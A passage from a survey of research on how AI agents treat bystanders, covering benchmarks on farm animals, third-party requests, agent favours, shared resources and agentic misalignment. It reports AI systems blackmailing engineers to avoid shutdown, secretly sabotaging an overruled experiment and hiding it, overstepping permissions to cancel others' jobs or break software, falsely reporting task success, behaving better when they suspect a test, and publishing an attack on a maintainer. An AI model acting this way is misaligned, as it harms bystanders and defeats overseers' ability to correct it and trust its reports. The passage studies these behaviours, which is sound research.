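An animal in the pasture resembles a human bystander in that it gets in the way, the agent can hurt it, and it has no part in the agent's goal. Unlike a person, it cannot object, explain itself or report harm to the manufacturer. Developers have presumably also trained their models much more heavily against harming people than against harming opossums, so the 98.8% is not a reliable estimate of how agents would treat pedestrians.

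Low rates of harm also need careful interpretation. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by up to 24.5 percentage points, and over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues infer that some of the restraint protects the farmer's property, though the models may also have regarded some wild animals as pests. GPT-5.6 Sol spared 99% of both the animals and the hay bales, and gave damage as its reason for sparing the bales. An agent that spares things because they have an owner might not spare a bystander that nobody owns.

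The game includes one human bystander, the neighbour whose corn grows across the fence. Every model took some of it, and adding morality to the briefing made no significant difference. Even Terra took three of the neighbour's five crops per shift. The neighbour's field was one entry in a list of destinations, whereas an animal stopped the tractor and prompted a question. The kill rates therefore measure how a model responds when a harm is pointed out to it, which will rarely happen for a robot in a kitchen.

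*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models would harm people. It gave models the role of a manager who must choose between an option that meets a business goal but harms some people and a safer option that does worse. In a parallel set of scenarios, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. GPT-4o chose the option that was safe for people in 44% of cases, GPT-5 in about 88% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96%. But Sonnet 4 also sacrificed the business goal to protect the objects in about 87% of cases, so much of its caution was not specific to people. Models that chose the harmful option could generally identify it as harmful when asked, so their failure was in giving the harm too little weight. For some models, adding a sentence that stressed the goal lowered the rate of safe choices by more than ten percentage points.

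These models are older, and the harms were mostly indirect, such as a small percentage of workers getting minor injuries. A person directly in front of a vehicle is a much clearer case. Scarcity may also matter. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put 11 models in a simulation where they could take a forbidden resource that people needed, and shortages led many of the models to make more unethical choices. The tractors in HarvestBench always had enough fuel, so it doesn't show what the same models would do when a detour could end the harvest.

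### Requests from people who are not the user

An agent can also give a bystander too much influence. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) takes 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps and creates versions of each with something added to the surroundings. In one example, the user asks the agent to change a payment password to one the user has picked. Michael, a real acquaintance of the user who has no right to choose the password, has emailed to say that it is too short and the agent should use another.

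Lia and Dipta call their benchmark BACKDROP and define the cost of such a request as

1 − (pass rate with the request)/(pass rate without it)

Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the tasks without the request and 45.6% with it, so it lost just over half of its successes. GPT-6 Astra lost about a quarter and Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly three-quarters. The average loss across 16 models was 42.2%. Stronger models lost more, and they were also more likely to come across the messages. In about half of the runs where the agent read the request, the agent acted on it and told the user that the task had succeeded. Few agents stopped and said that they could not finish.

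Instructions hidden in a record, the standard form of attack in security tests, caused an average loss of only 9.7%. The agents had apparently become resistant to anonymous text but not to requests from acquaintances. The requests also differ in content, since Michael proposes a plausible correction to the task, while the hidden text asks for something unrelated. And in most scenarios, the user had told the agent to read their texts or emails, which may have implied that those messages could amend the task. The 42.2% therefore applies to agents that have some reason to take the message seriously, as they often would in an office.

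Respecting a bystander is different from doing what she asks. An agent respects her if it avoids damaging what is hers, including her body, her belongings and her ability to go on with what she is doing. If Michael asks the agent to stop sending him payment requests, respect is a reason to stop, because the requests go to his account. If he says that his bank details have changed, the agent should tell the user. The agent can ignore his opinion about the user's password without wronging him, because he has no say over the password. The robot arm faced the same question when the cook pushed it away from her hot pan or pushed the bread knife to get thinner slices.

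A model can do well at one of these and badly at the other. GPT-5.6 Sol drove over fewer than 1% of the animals under the morality briefing, but lost nearly two-thirds of its successes when a third party asked for a change. An agent that ignored everyone except its user would get a perfect result on Michael's request, but it would also ignore a colleague who writes that the file it is about to delete is hers. Designers should test agents with a single sender who makes some requests about her own affairs and others about the user's.

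### Favours at a third party's expense

The agents that Choudhury and colleagues studied did each other favours without being told to help. Two agents, called Alice and Bob, had separate tasks and files in a shared code repository. When Alice needed a change to one of Bob's files, she was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer was unavailable for most of the experiment. Bob had permission to edit his own files, so he could make the change for her. He got no reward for doing so, and the change might break software belonging to an absent team.

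At least one such favour occurred in 58.8% of the runs. On tasks where the obvious change would break the absent team's software, 43.7% of the favours broke it, although a harmless alternative always existed. Bob volunteered about half of all favours, acting on a request that Alice had addressed only to the reviewer. Bob's helpfulness towards Alice, who was present, sometimes harmed the absent team, a bystander that couldn't object or block anyone.

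Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the harmless alternative on these tasks, while the other three models caused harm in a quarter to three-quarters of the favours they did. All four had the same instructions, so the difference must come from the models, though the study can't separate the effects of safety training from those of general ability.

Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies on one of the more harmful models, GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 61%, but didn't change the share that caused harm. Telling them to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, but Alice's tasks then failed. A penalty specifically for harming the absent team, rather than for side effects in general, cut the harmful share from 44% to 24%. Telling the agents which earlier change had broken the other team's software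 cut it slightly further, to 21%, and the agents helped each other more than before. They could choose a safer edit once they knew who depended on the file.

### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

Each person in an office may soon have an agent of their own. From the point of view of one agent, all the other users are then bystanders. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with a single agent, the coordinator, that serves everyone. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings with up to five models:

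- researchers who share a computing budget
- programmers who share the machines that test their code before a release
- patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic
- groups who place a food order or make a booking together

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers ask for more computing than the budget allows. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, separate agents that could message one another reached 30%, and agents that could not communicate reached 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

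GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, just as the apple gatherers brought in a larger harvest after they learned to remove one another. A group score can therefore improve because one user's agent has cancelled another user's work.

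The clinic produced the opposite problem. An urgent patient can get an appointment only if the agent moves a routine patient, and the scenario counts as a success only when both have appointments. When Opus 5's separate agents failed, they often gave the urgent patient a later day instead of moving anybody. They accommodated the routine patient, whom a delay would hardly have harmed, at the expense of the person they were serving. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit and to act on information from relatives, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without those instructions.

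Some of what looks like disregard for other people occurred because agents had not read their messages. In the group orders, one user asked for something specific, such as a side dish only. The coordinator fulfilled that request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that finalised the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but it had the message in front of it when finalising in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 met the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in unchanged reruns.

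The coordinator has an unfair advantage in these comparisons because it sees everyone's requests from the start and also has a duty to everyone. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the wider duty. Unlike the assistant that disempowered a bystander while helping its user, a coordinator serves everyone who shares the resource. There are still people outside that group whom it doesn't serve, and people who don't know one another may not want to give the same agent access to their calendars and budgets. Paliskara and colleagues got some of the same benefit by adding a team lead with no jobs of its own. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, these teams outperformed the coordinator when there were four or eight users.

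### People who stand between a model and its goal

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which, unlike in the cases so far, a person's decision threatened a model's assigned goal or its continued operation, and the model had a harmful way to resist. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes did resist this way, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios were all fictional, and the people in them often had authority over the model, so the tests are closer to cases of interruption than to encounters with bystanders. But they do show models using a person's secrets against her because she was in the way.

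Newer models do much better on the same tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option, and according to Heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says the same of every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. In a very small replication with four models from three companies, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found only refusals and unfinished, hedging answers. It also cautions that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

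Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a model worked as a research assistant, and the project lead had overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this from the team in 11. The other 11 models concealed an intervention in only one of their 220 combined runs. Most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

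In another of their scenarios, the bystanders are investors, and the user, a company founder, asks the model to send them a notice with a misleading figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent it and later helped to hide the evidence. In another, it sent the notice, discovered the deception, and warned the investors while the founder was away, although he had told it to stop. Refusing to send the figure would have protected the investors without the model taking over the founder's affairs. Respecting bystanders usually requires an agent to stop harming them, and much less often to act on their behalf.

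### Training, instructions or reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about training because they changed the training and kept the tests fixed. They concluded that the earlier models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no practice in using tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had absorbed from ordinary text, including stories about machines that turn on people. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

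The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in scenarios very similar to the test. This reduced the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, reduced it to about 1%. These conversations looked nothing like the test, which makes it more likely that the improvement extends to other situations. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that resembled the test and scored almost perfectly, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations that did not. A robot trained only with pedestrians who step aside has the same weakness when it meets pedestrians who don't.

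Changing the situation can also have a large effect without further training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment in which giving ten models an outside channel for raising concerns reduced blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%. A model with an acceptable way to object has less reason to use a harmful one. Similarly, the corridor robot took the detour when no lock was available.

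In the farm game, the written instruction made the largest difference for most of the reasoning models, but it worked badly in the two that Brazilek and colleagues retested without reasoning. It made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini or Mistral Small, which have no reasoning mode. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately under the morality briefing, drove over 0.6% of the animals whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high. Its training may have made long deliberation unnecessary, but nobody has reported what it does without the moral instruction. Four bullet points can undo much of what a prompt achieves, so training is the safer place for a designer to put concern for bystanders.

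### Tests that a model may recognise

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. Brazilek and colleagues checked for this by telling two models more about the farm game, with morality still in the briefing. These are again the shares of animals driven over:

| What the model knows | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual briefing | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| This is an evaluation | 10.1% | 5.8% |
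| Animal treatment counts towards the score | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5's rate nearly halved when it knew it was in an evaluation, while Haiku's changed no more than chance could explain. The last row shows that both models could spare almost every animal. Since they didn't do so under the usual briefing, they had probably not worked out what the researchers were counting. But that briefing did tell them that somebody was scoring their morality, so even the usual figures may be better than those of a model driving a real tractor.

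Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. DeepSeek's reasoning at one point treated killing an animal as acceptable because "it's a game". In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion had any effect. Counting these remarks also misses runs in which a model suspects a test without writing so.

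In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected code it had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used Python library that he helps maintain. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh was a bystander because he neither used nor controlled the agent, but his refusal blocked its task. The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment and, according to The Decoder, claimed neither to have ordered the post nor to have read it before it appeared. The operator has a reason to play down their own part. This is also a single case, and nobody has counted how many agents had code rejected that month and how many of them responded this way.
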